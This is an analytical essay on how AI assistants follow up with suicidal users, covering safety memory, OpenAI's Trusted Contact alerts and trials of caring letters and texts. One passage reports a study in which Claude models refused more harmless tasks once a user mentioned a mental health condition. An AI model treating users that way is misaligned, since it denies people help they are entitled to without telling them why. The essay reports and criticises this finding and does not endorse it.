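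There is also evidence that memory makes some people more open. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion apps described feeling heard as the relationship went on, and some shared more than they had intended. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), by contrast, kept sensitive subjects from the assistant. Ruth might do both, sharing openly until the first unexpected message and holding back afterwards.

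A company could make users less afraid to disclose that they are at risk by explaining in advance what would lead it to contact them and asking for permission. But those who refuse may include the people it most needs to reach. The company would also struggle to tell whether the policy had discouraged others from disclosing risk, because it can't count disclosures that people decide not to make, and a fall in flagged conversations would look like success.

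### After the crisis has passed

Suppose that two years later, Ruth is well. She is moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and she asks the assistant how to find a new home for her cat. If it still remembers Monday's conversation, it may reply with a crisis line number. A friend would have seen her recover, but the assistant has only what she typed, and people seldom write to an assistant to say they feel fine.

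Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Fewer than 5% were saved at the user's explicit request. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turned passing complaints into lasting traits, for example by recording that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't report how often this happened. ChatGPT also seems to have been somewhat less likely to save stigmatized conditions, including mental health conditions, which made up 8% of the health disclosures in conversations but under 5% of those in memory. The data predate OpenAI's newer memory system, which is supposed to revise old entries.

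Disclosing a mental health condition can change how a model treats a user, even when the condition is irrelevant to the task. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models a short description of a user, then added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." With that sentence, refusals of a set of harmless tasks rose from 38% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effects were modest and often not statistically reliable, and newer models have since replaced these two. The tasks were also harmless versions of malicious ones, so they invited more suspicion than ordinary requests would. Even so, a user who discloses a condition could get less help and never find out why.

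Fear of being labelled "at risk" may keep people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. The review *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* cites focus groups in which people aged 16 to 25 gave labels such as "risk" as a reason not to talk about these thoughts.

The natural remedy is an expiry date. A note about Monday could disappear after a few weeks or months, and Ruth could delete it sooner. But a past suicide attempt remains a risk factor for a long time, which is one reason doctors keep it in a patient's records. A short limit protects people who recover, but the note will be gone if a crisis returns later, and the argument about labels gives a company no basis for choosing the limit.

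### Who answers at 3 a.m.?

A check-in message also suggests to Ruth that someone wants to know how she is. Suppose she sees Wednesday's notification but doesn't answer until 3 a.m., when she writes that things are worse and she doesn't feel safe. The assistant can reply within seconds and give her the number of a crisis line again. Unless the company employs people to read such replies, no human will know what she wrote. She might have called her sister or the crisis line if she hadn't thought she had already reached someone.

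Ruth could have written the same thing without a notification, and she more or less did on Monday, when she chose to confide in a chatbot. But on Wednesday the company invited her to confide, so it should take some responsibility for what she writes back.

Some users already treat an assistant as if it were a therapist. A woman described on Stephanie Hepburn's podcast *CrisisTalk* had a human therapist but didn't confide in them. Instead, she told ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry, that she planned to kill herself. Unprompted messages would make an assistant more convincing in that role.

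A company can correct the impression by telling users that nobody is there. A clinician named Whiteside told Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should always remind users that they are talking to machines. Wednesday's message could also warn Ruth that nobody is monitoring her replies. But someone in crisis may not take in a disclaimer, and a clearer one may make the message less comforting.

Hiring people to answer would solve the problem, but it would be a large undertaking. If ChatGPT messaged 1.35 million users a week and one in a hundred replied that things had got worse, staff would have to handle about 13,500 urgent conversations a week, or nearly 2,000 a day.

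### Entanglement

Suppose the check-ins go well. Ruth answers one every evening for months. She stops telling her sister how she is, because the assistant always asks first. When the price goes up, she pays it because no other app has her history. Then the company retires the feature, as OpenAI retired Pulse, or locks her account by mistake. The check-ins stop, and nobody else expects to hear from her.

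This is entanglement, in which an assistant becomes so involved in a person's private life that the person is harmed if they leave it or it fails. It differs from dependence, which is reliance that someone finds hard to reduce and that harms their life or other relationships. Ruth might spend five minutes a day on the check-ins and find it easy to cut down. A company that looked only for excessive use would miss the harm, which could stay hidden until the arrangement ended.

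Dorri and Zwick describe how people come to depend on an assistant's record of their lives, while the company does not depend on what they remember. If they can't take the record with them, switching to another product means starting again. Several of the companion app users in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* worried more about the company losing their data than about it having too much. They had chosen an app designed for companionship, so they were probably more attached to it than most people are to a general assistant.

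Human care creates the same risk, and Ruth would also suffer if a therapist she trusted retired. But patients can expect a therapist to warn them before retiring and help them find someone else. An AI company could do something similar by agreeing on an end date with Ruth at the start, letting her take her history elsewhere, and using the check-ins to encourage her to call her sister. The end date might still fall in a bad week. The company would then have to either stop the check-ins just when she needed them or continue and make them harder for her to give up.

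## The middle course: limited safety memory and alerts to a trusted person

People who take a third position also worry about users who never come back, but they accept that an AI company is a poor choice to send follow-up messages. They think the assistant should remember a danger for a limited time and answer more carefully during that time. If somebody needs to ask Ruth how she is, it should be a person she knows. ChatGPT would keep a short note about Monday and her sister would get a text, but the assistant would not message Ruth on Wednesday.

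Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now. Interviewed by Frances (2025) in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, she said chatbots should be more like bridges than therapists. They can give someone a sense of connection for a few minutes and then guide them to a person. The more distressed the user, the harder the chatbot should push toward human contact.

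OpenAI has built both a limited safety memory and alerts to a trusted person. It announced the alerts, called Trusted Contact, on May 7, 2026, and the memory, called safety summaries, a week later. It has not said whether the two systems share information.

### A note kept apart from ordinary memory

Suppose Ruth asks on Thursday how much of a common painkiller she can safely take in a day. A model with no record of Monday will probably answer as if she has a headache. A safety summary gives the model a few factual lines about Monday, and the model might then withhold some details, try to calm the situation or direct her to help.

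OpenAI describes only this silent use of the summary. It does not mention ChatGPT using the summary to ask Ruth how she has been since Monday or to message her first.

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long the model should take that context into account. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI reserves it for "rare, high-risk situations" but has not published the threshold. Ruth's message on Monday seems to meet it, but a message saying only that she couldn't go on like this might not.

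Ordinary memory is used for personalization, while a safety summary is supposed to be used only for a serious safety concern. Common Sense Media's findings on Meta AI are a good reason to keep the two separate. The nonprofit, which assesses technology for children, found that Meta AI's memory concentrated on the most worrying things teenagers had mentioned, such as self-harm or extreme weight loss goals, and that Meta AI then brought them up repeatedly. A narrow note with an expiry date should make this less likely.

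There is also a clinical reason for assistants to keep some safety information. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that past suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. They wrote the primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups.

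OpenAI says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time", but doesn't say how long. A week would cover Ruth's question on Thursday but little of the period after a serious crisis. A year would be hard to tell apart from long-term memory. OpenAI also doesn't say whether Ruth can read, correct or delete the summary, or whether deleting Monday's conversation also deletes the summary.

Ruth can't opt out of this, or any other safety use of context, by turning memory off. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but that limit applies only to the chat, so Ruth can't learn from it how long a summary would last.

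### What OpenAI's tests leave unclear

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. The 39% figure matters most for Ruth because her disclosure and later questions are in separate conversations.

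OpenAI did not publish the starting rates or say whether it was reporting relative gains or percentage points. A relative gain of 39% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 28%, which would be a poor result, or from 70% to 97%, which would be an excellent one. If the figure means percentage points, a starting rate of 20% would have risen to 59%.

No success rate can exceed 100%, so if OpenAI's 39% gain is relative, the earlier system succeeded in at most 72% of these tests. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier system succeeded in at most 61%. Either way, it failed at least 28% of them. The tests were deliberately hard cases, so this isn't the failure rate in everyday use, but it suggests that the problem was real.

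It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the summaries, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to use safety context more carefully as well and reported the combined effect. The company also decided what counted as a safe response, so the tests measure whether ChatGPT did what OpenAI wanted, not whether anyone was safer afterwards.

OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could reflect many small errors or fewer serious ones. It would be about the same if two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or if five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1.

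On Monday, Ruth wrote that she had been thinking about killing herself. If the summary recorded instead that she had made a plan, ChatGPT might answer her too cautiously for weeks, and she would have no obvious way to find out why.

OpenAI checked whether the extra context made ordinary answers worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without it. That is reassuring for ordinary requests, such as help with a letter to a landlord. The harder case is a question the summary is supposed to affect, such as the one about painkillers, when the user really has a headache.

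### How an alert would reach Ruth's sister

Ruth would need to set up Trusted Contact before her crisis. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that an adult with a personal account can nominate one other adult. Ruth would enter her sister's email address and, ideally, a phone number. Her sister doesn't need a ChatGPT account.

Ruth's sister then receives an invitation that explains the role, and she has a week to accept. The feature stays off until she accepts. If she declines or doesn't respond, OpenAI tells Ruth, who can choose someone else. Ruth can remove her sister later, and her sister can withdraw at any time.

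On Monday night, automated monitoring flags the conversation. When OpenAI launched the feature, it described the trigger as talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern, but its help page now refers to suicide instead. The feature may therefore no longer cover someone who self-injures but does not want to die.

ChatGPT then warns Ruth that it may notify her sister. It encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI requires this warning before a reviewer can see the conversation or her sister can get an alert.

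The warning is the most considerate part of the design, because it lets Ruth tell her sister in her own words before OpenAI does. But she might also end the conversation if the warning makes her feel she has said too much. OpenAI doesn't mention a button to cancel the alert at this point. She could remove her sister in settings, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that would stop a review already under way.

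Next, a small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. They can keep some false alarms from frightening Ruth's sister, but this means a stranger may read what Ruth wrote. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour but has not published how often it succeeds.

If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, Ruth's sister gets a short notice by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI's sample notice says that the person "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", asks the recipient to reach out, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It includes no quotations or chat history.

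Leaving out the details protects Ruth, but it means her sister has to ask whether Ruth mentioned a passing thought or a plan for that night. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to begin gently, ask plainly about suicide if she is worried, and agree on a time to talk again. If Ruth doesn't answer, her sister should try another way to reach her and could ask someone else Ruth trusts to check on her. If she thinks Ruth is in immediate danger, she should call emergency services.

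Ruth's sister therefore takes over the follow-up. She can call on Tuesday and again on Friday, and she may hear in Ruth's voice that things are getting worse. She can also drive over, which an assistant can't do.

The arrangement is slow for an emergency, and OpenAI says it is not an emergency service. If monitoring flagged the conversation at half past eleven and the review took an hour, the text would arrive when Ruth's sister was probably asleep. OpenAI also does not describe a step in which the sister reports back, so the company could know how many alerts it had sent without knowing whether anyone had spoken to Ruth. Draper wanted crisis lines to close this gap with a second call.

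### The earlier alerts to parents

OpenAI tried this approach on teenagers first. The controls announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) let a parent and a teenager link their accounts once one had accepted the other's invitation. If the system detected signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, trained staff reviewed the case. If they saw acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text and phone notification, unless the parent had opted out. The company expected some false alarms but preferred them to not alerting parents.

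The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI shares only what they need to help keep the teenager safe. OpenAI now also alerts parents if it has banned the teenager's account over conversations about violence. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then informs the parent.

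Adults have more control over Trusted Contact than teenagers have over parental alerts. They choose the recipient and are warned before any review, while OpenAI's description of the parental alerts mentions no such warning to the teenager. That difference may be reasonable, since parents have responsibilities toward a child that a trusted contact doesn't have toward an adult. But parental alerts stop when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18. After that, no one will be alerted unless the user finds Trusted Contact and sets it up.

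### Finding the feature

Few users may know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a small test in September, four months after the launch. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a message about the feature. Neither had her editor or several other users they asked.

Chatterjee's colleague Megan Lim then opened her first ChatGPT account. ChatGPT prompted her to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about the feature directly, ChatGPT couldn't find it and suggested that she might be thinking of another app. After Chatterjee corrected it, ChatGPT said that the feature existed and that users had to turn it on in settings.

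The mistaken answer may be specific to spoken conversations. Lim appears to have been using voice mode, and an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available there yet. Its absence from voice mode wouldn't explain why nobody had told existing users about the feature. The spokesperson also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so a test with a handful of people is the best public evidence on how visible the feature is.

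The spokesperson said that in typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Ruth would get that suggestion on Monday night. Her sister could not receive an alert until she accepted the invitation, which she might not do until morning or the weekend.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That seems right, and it would take little effort. Doctors' offices ask new patients for an emergency contact, and OpenAI could do the same when people open an account.

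Whiteside tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with people from their peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. The participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they had already joined a group to talk about suicide, so they were probably more willing than most to involve another person.

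Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who has never told anyone may therefore ignore a chatbot's suggestion to nominate a friend. Lockman also pointed out that a trained clinician helps a patient work out whom to choose, which a chatbot can't replicate. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

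Choosing the right trusted person matters because relationships change. If Ruth nominated her sister in January and they fell out in June, an alert in the autumn would go to someone she no longer confides in. A yearly reminder to review the choice would help.

### What other companies do

Most other companies try to get the user to a crisis line during the conversation. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect talk of suicide or self-harm in conversations with Claude and display a banner with sources of help. Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of AI companies as of February 2026 lists no alert to a friend or relative among Anthropic's measures. Parental alerts would make little sense for Claude, since Anthropic allows only adults to use it and disables accounts that seem to belong to minors, as ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats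 suggest suicide* (2026) notes.

Google's *An update on our mental health work* introduced a "one-touch" connection to a crisis line in Gemini for conversations that suggest a suicide or self-harm crisis. The user can call, text, chat or visit the crisis line's website. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that once the user has engaged with the card with these options, it stays on screen as the conversation continues. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines expand their capacity. Whiteside had asked AI companies for that kind of funding so that people would be ready to answer when a chatbot refers someone.

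A card in Monday's conversation would have helped Ruth only on Monday. Neither Anthropic's banner nor Google's card involves anyone who might call her later in the week.

Meta has gone furthest in alerting other people. In July 2026, it began to notify parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm (Meta, 2026). An AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intention is ambiguous. The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

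Meta already alerted supervising parents when teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reports that the company extended these alerts to Facebook in October.

Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. First responders could therefore visit an adult user of Meta AI who has not nominated a trusted person.

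That would be a considerable change for the industry. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred suicidal chatbot users to the police or connected them directly with human support. They also heard that members of some minority groups face a higher risk of police violence, which could add to the fear of being hospitalized that already keeps some people silent. The coalition that Whiteside belongs to has urged AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", meaning responses that rely on police or confinement.

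Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison doesn't cover the crisis features of Character.AI, a companion app where users chat with invented characters. They focused on general assistants because those have more users.

### What Partnership on AI recommends

In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's offices in New York for a two-day workshop on suicide and self-harm. They included staff from AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal. The resulting documents contain no recommendation on whether companies should keep a safety memory or alert a relative. Saltz and Leibowicz say more detailed guidance is still to come.

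The participants wanted shared tests, because each company currently grades its own system by its own standards, as OpenAI did with the safety summaries. They also wanted a trusted outside body to hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them. Finally, they called for common practices on what a chatbot should do before, during and after a crisis, which would have to address follow-up.

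The workshop also identified the "warm handoff" as a largely unsolved problem. In a warm handoff, a clinician personally connects a patient with the next source of help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Trusted Contact is a partial version, because the person it brings in gets an automated text and has to start the conversation alone.

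Improving the alert would not solve the problem that some users don't want to be handed over to a person at all. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June, lists this among the open challenges, because some people prefer talking to AI.

One participant in the preparations suggested that a chatbot might act as a "gatekeeper", a modest role that suits the middle course. Suicide prevention programs train ordinary people, such as teachers, as gatekeepers who ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. A gatekeeper needs no clinical license and is not expected to become the person's therapist.

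### Objections from both sides

People who favour reaching out can object that the middle course follows up only with users who have someone to nominate. Ruth has a sister, but a user with no close friends or family would get only a more careful answer. So would the people Lockman described, who have relatives but are convinced they would be a burden to them. If such a person never opens the app again, the safety summary will expire unused.

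Supporters of the middle course can reply that these people need human contact more than anyone, and that a notification from an app is a poor substitute. A crisis line could follow up with users who agree to it, but the companies haven't built such a service, and crisis lines might not have the staff to provide it. Until it exists, isolated users get no follow-up, and a message from the assistant might be better than nothing. Whiteside's coalition seems open to combining the approaches, since it also recommends that AI developers draw on caring contacts.

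People who think contact should be left to the user have less reason to object to Trusted Contact, because Ruth chooses her sister, gets a warning and can end the arrangement. Some people will still confide less once they know an alert is possible, but they can avoid the alert by not signing up.

The safety summary is harder to defend to them, because Ruth never agreed to it and can't turn it off. They may also doubt that it will stay limited. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for other dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a system that began with suicidal users could later keep notes on many other people.

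The reply is that someone looking for a way to die could turn the summaries off, then ask for information that ChatGPT would otherwise withhold. This justifies making the summaries compulsory, but not hiding them. OpenAI could show Ruth what her summary contains and when it will expire, and let her report mistakes, without letting her turn it off.

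## Whether follow-up messages prevent suicide attempts

No one knows whether Wednesday's message would help Ruth, which makes it harder to choose between the three positions. A company would need a strong reason not to send such messages if they clearly prevented suicide attempts, but there would be little benefit to weigh against the risks to Ruth's privacy if they clearly didn't.

The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly chose who would get letters, texts or e-mails after a crisis. Most participants had been in hospital, but Ruth has not. The messages also arrived unprompted, so the trials tested getting back in touch with people and are a poor guide to following up during a chat.

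### Motto's letters

Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team interviewed 3,005 patients, for two to four hours each, who had been admitted to nine psychiatric units in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. Thirty days after the patients went home, the team found that 843 of them had refused treatment or dropped out, and randomly assigned 389 of these to receive letters and 454 to receive nothing. The team sent each person in the letter group 24 letters over five years, monthly for the first four months, every two months for the rest of the first year, and every three months after that.

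After two years, an estimated 1.7% of the people in the letter group had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of the others. At that difference of 1.9 percentage points, the team prevented about one suicide for every 53 people they wrote to. That would be a large effect for such short letters, but the estimate depends on only 23 deaths, seven in the letter group and 16 in the other.

Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom reported a p-value of 0.043 for this difference. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the letters made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps in the direction they had predicted. A two-tailed test, which counts gaps in both directions, would have roughly doubled the p-value to 0.09, above the usual threshold.

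A one-tailed test makes sense when a result in the opposite direction would mean the same as no result. Here it would not, because a letter from a psychiatric hospital could conceivably upset someone, and that would be important to know. The published margins of error range from four fewer suicides per 100 people to a very slight increase.

The advantage also disappeared, and it began to shrink while the letters were still arriving. From the third year to the fifteenth, 18 people in the letter group died by suicide, compared with 10 in the other group. After 15 years the totals were 25 and 26, or 6.4% of the letter group and 5.7% of the others. Motto suspected that the letters had become too infrequent and then stopped too soon. The letters may also have postponed some deaths, which would still be a substantial benefit, or the early gap may have been partly due to chance.

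Most recipients seem to have tolerated or liked the letters. About a quarter sent a positive reply, and only 11 of the 389 asked the team to stop.

The team could not write to 223 other patients, who had died within a month of leaving hospital, could not be traced, or didn't answer three inquiries. These patients were among those at greatest risk, and 35 of them (15.7%) died by suicide within five years. An assistant might reach a few such people, because people often keep the same phone when they move house.

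The figure of 53 does not apply to Ruth, whose risk is probably much lower. If users like her had a tenth of the risk of Motto's patients and messages reduced it by the same proportion, a company would have to write to about 530 of them to prevent one suicide in two years. The messages would still cost very little, but any small harm they did to the other 529 would matter more.

### Texts and e-mails

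Katherine Comtois, a suicide researcher at the University of Washington, led a trial of caring texts with 658 American soldiers and Marines who had suicidal thoughts. Half of them got 11 texts over a year in addition to standard care. The first came after a day, the second after a week, and one on the person's birthday. Wednesday's message to Ruth would come similarly early, two days after her disclosure. Motto's letters started later, more than a month after the patient left hospital.

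The texts had no significant effect on either of the trial's main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and the number of people who needed hospital admission or medical evacuation. However, 9.0% of those who got texts had attempted suicide by the end of the year, compared with 14.9% of the others. That difference is large if it is real, but attempts were one of several secondary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. The team also couldn't assess 196 participants at the end of the year, more than three times the 55 people known to have made an attempt.

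Later accounts of this trial contradict each other. Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* that the trial found no significant effect on suicide attempts, but they don't mention its secondary result. Task & Purpose's *Yes, your supportive texts to your battle buddy actually help* has a headline that credits the texts with preventing suicide, as if that secondary result were settled.

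Task & Purpose also quotes an editorial in which the psychiatrist Murray Stein and colleagues doubted that 11 texts a year would make soldiers feel more connected, since soldiers already live and work among other people. If they are right, people who are more isolated might benefit more, though the trial did not test this. Such a benefit would strengthen the case for contacting users who have nobody to nominate as a trusted contact.

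E-mail has done less well. In *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention*, Luxton, Smolenski and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,318 psychiatric inpatients to receive 13 caring e-mails over two years or usual care alone. They found no difference in self-reported suicide attempts or hospital readmissions. Three people in the e-mail group and seven in the other group died by suicide, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Luxton and colleagues concluded that their trial was too small to show whether the e-mails worked.

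### Combining the trials

The meta-analysis *Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023) combined six randomised trials with 6,218 participants, including only trials that followed Motto's original idea. People who received caring contacts were less likely to attempt suicide in the first year, but this protection was no longer clear after two years. The results for suicide deaths, emergency visits and hospital admissions were compatible with either a benefit or a harm.

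Homan and colleagues searched more broadly and found 36 trials of short treatments and follow-up contacts for adults who had attempted suicide. Of these, 23 had usable results on further attempts. The combined odds ratio was 0.72, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.95. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer attempts in the treated group. If 16 in 100 people would otherwise make another attempt, an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce that to about 12.

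Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Homan and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, which uses the pattern of published results to estimate how many trials are missing and what they would have found. It added four imaginary trials and raised the odds ratio to 0.84, or about 14 people in 100 instead of 12. The margin of error then ran from 0.61 to 1.15, so the benefit was no longer statistically significant. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when trials differ as much as these did, and Homan and colleagues' other checks found no sign of missing trials, so the corrected figure is more a reason for caution than a better estimate.

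Most of the trials tested something other than a message like Wednesday's, which is a bigger problem for citing this result in its favour. Seventeen of the 36 tested short courses of psychotherapy, which averaged five sessions of about 80 minutes. Only 11 tested remote contact alone, such as postcards or phone calls, and Homan and colleagues give no separate result for its effect on further attempts. The only trial that used digital technology tested an online worksheet for avoiding self-harm, which Homan and colleagues list as ineffective. Their analysis doesn't include Motto's letters, Comtois's texts or Luxton's e-mails.

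Some trials of contact have also had worrying results. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* (Milner, Spittal and colleagues, 2016) lists a pilot in Manchester in which patients who got a leaflet, phone calls and letters harmed themselves significantly more often than those who didn't. Homan and colleagues list the same trial as a success. Milner and colleagues are probably right, because Nav Kapur, who led the pilot, co-wrote their paper. Kapur's team suggested that the contact had made people more willing to go to hospital, so staff recorded more of the self-harm that was already happening. That is plausible, but a company that saw hospital visits rise after it started sending messages should not assume that the same explanation applies.

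A trial in five countries combined an information session with follow-up contacts. Milner and colleagues report significantly fewer suicides among the people who received this help, but more suicide attempts at three of the five sites.

### Letters from a crisis line

The study closest to Ruth's situation concerns people who had contacted a crisis line. In June 2020, the US Veterans Crisis Line began a caring letters program that sent each veteran nine friendly cards over a year. Every envelope also contained a card with the crisis line's number and details of mental health services. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) studied the program in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, which they believe is the largest study of caring contacts so far.

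In one trial, researchers sent cards to 94,310 veterans and randomised only who signed them. Half the veterans got cards signed by a clinician, and half got cards signed by a fellow veteran. Both signatories worked with the crisis line, and the recipients had met neither of them. Within a year, 7.4% of the fellow-veteran group and 7.6% of the clinician group had attempted suicide. The two groups also had similar death rates and used health care about equally.

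Both senders were human strangers, so this result doesn't show that the sender is irrelevant or that software could do the job. And if the cards did nothing to prevent attempts, changing who signed them couldn't have changed the result.

Reger and colleagues had to rely on a non-randomised comparison to test whether the cards themselves helped. They compared 87,926 veterans who got cards with 139,576 cases in which a veteran got none, either because the call came before the program began or because the caller had given too little information. In both groups, just under 8% attempted suicide within a year. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in two groups, was 1.02, where 1 means no difference. The margin of error ran from 0.95 to 1.09, which makes it unlikely that the cards reduced attempts by anything like the halving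 of suicides seen in the first two years of Motto's trial.

The comparison has weaknesses that might hide a benefit. All the veterans who got cards had called during the pandemic, while many of the others had called before it. Cards may also have led people into care, where staff were more likely to learn of an attempt and record it.

After adjustment, veterans who got cards started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate, and they were also more likely to be admitted to hospital. Without adjustment, card recipients were less likely than the others to have had an outpatient mental health visit during the year (71% compared with 75%). They had also been less likely to have such care in the year before they called, so some adjustment was necessary. The adjustment may well be correct, but the outpatient finding depends on it.

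If the cards did lead people into care, that could be valuable even if it didn't reduce attempts within a year. The resource card may have been the reason, since some veterans told interviewers they had used it to find treatment. Motto's letters didn't ask patients to do anything, and the sample he published mentions no services. If a company wanted Ruth to see a therapist, a message containing a phone number might work better than one that only wished her well.

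### What callers say about follow-up calls

People who have received follow-up calls from a crisis line are much more enthusiastic about them than the trial results suggest. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018) covers 550 callers who got follow-up calls from counselors at six American crisis centers. Among those who agreed to an interview, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves.

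*Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017), from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center in the United States, reports that nobody interviewed said the calls had made things worse, and that the people at highest risk felt they had benefited most. It also reports that people who got more calls were more likely to say the calls had helped. More calls may have done more good, but people who found them useful were probably more willing to keep answering the phone.

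The headline of SPRC's summary overstates the evidence, because the study had no control group and most people who consider suicide do not go on to kill themselves. People who disliked the calls may also have been less willing to be interviewed.

A later study is a reason to be careful with such answers. Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), and 88.1% said the original crisis call had stopped them from killing themselves. If the first call had already stopped nearly nine in ten, the follow-up can't also have been decisive for eight in ten unless many became suicidal again. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different callers and the danger can return after a good first call. But people may tend to credit whichever contact the interviewer asks about.

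Research on crisis lines often has this weakness. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published since 1990 and rated 80% at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. A crisis line without enough staff to call everyone back could run another by randomly choosing who gets a call from among the people who want one, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups.

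The interviews are better evidence of what people like. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, one patient said a nurse's follow-up calls were like having "a friend calling back to check in on me". Others found the calls intrusive when they came too often, or complained that nobody had agreed a schedule with them. Ruth might also find a notification on Wednesday afternoon intrusive, unless she had chosen the time.

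### Whether software could send the message

The closest evidence on messages from a machine comes from the trial by Stevens and colleagues, who tested automated texts at three hospitals in Sydney. Participants had come to hospital after harming themselves. Those in the text group got nine messages over a year, starting a month after they went home. Each message used the person's name, expressed concern and gave the numbers of crisis services. According to the trial's protocol, *SMS SOS* (2019), seven people who had experienced mental health problems or self-harm helped develop the wording. Recipients knew that the messages were automated and that they couldn't reply to them.

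Over two years, people who got the texts returned to hospital for self-harm 22% less often than those who didn't. Four people in the comparison group died by suicide and none in the text group, but that is too few deaths to tell whether the texts made a difference. The share of people who harmed themselves again was almost the same, at 24.1% with texts and 25.3% without, and so was the time until the first repeat. The texts didn't seem to stop people from harming themselves again, but people who harmed themselves again may have done so fewer times.

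A few people who go to hospital many times can shift an average like this. The benefit also appeared only among women, in an analysis that Stevens and colleagues hadn't planned. The researchers asked for consent only from patients assigned to the text group and excluded those who declined, which left 373 people with texts and 431 without. If the patients who declined were the most likely to return to hospital repeatedly, the texts would look more effective than they were.

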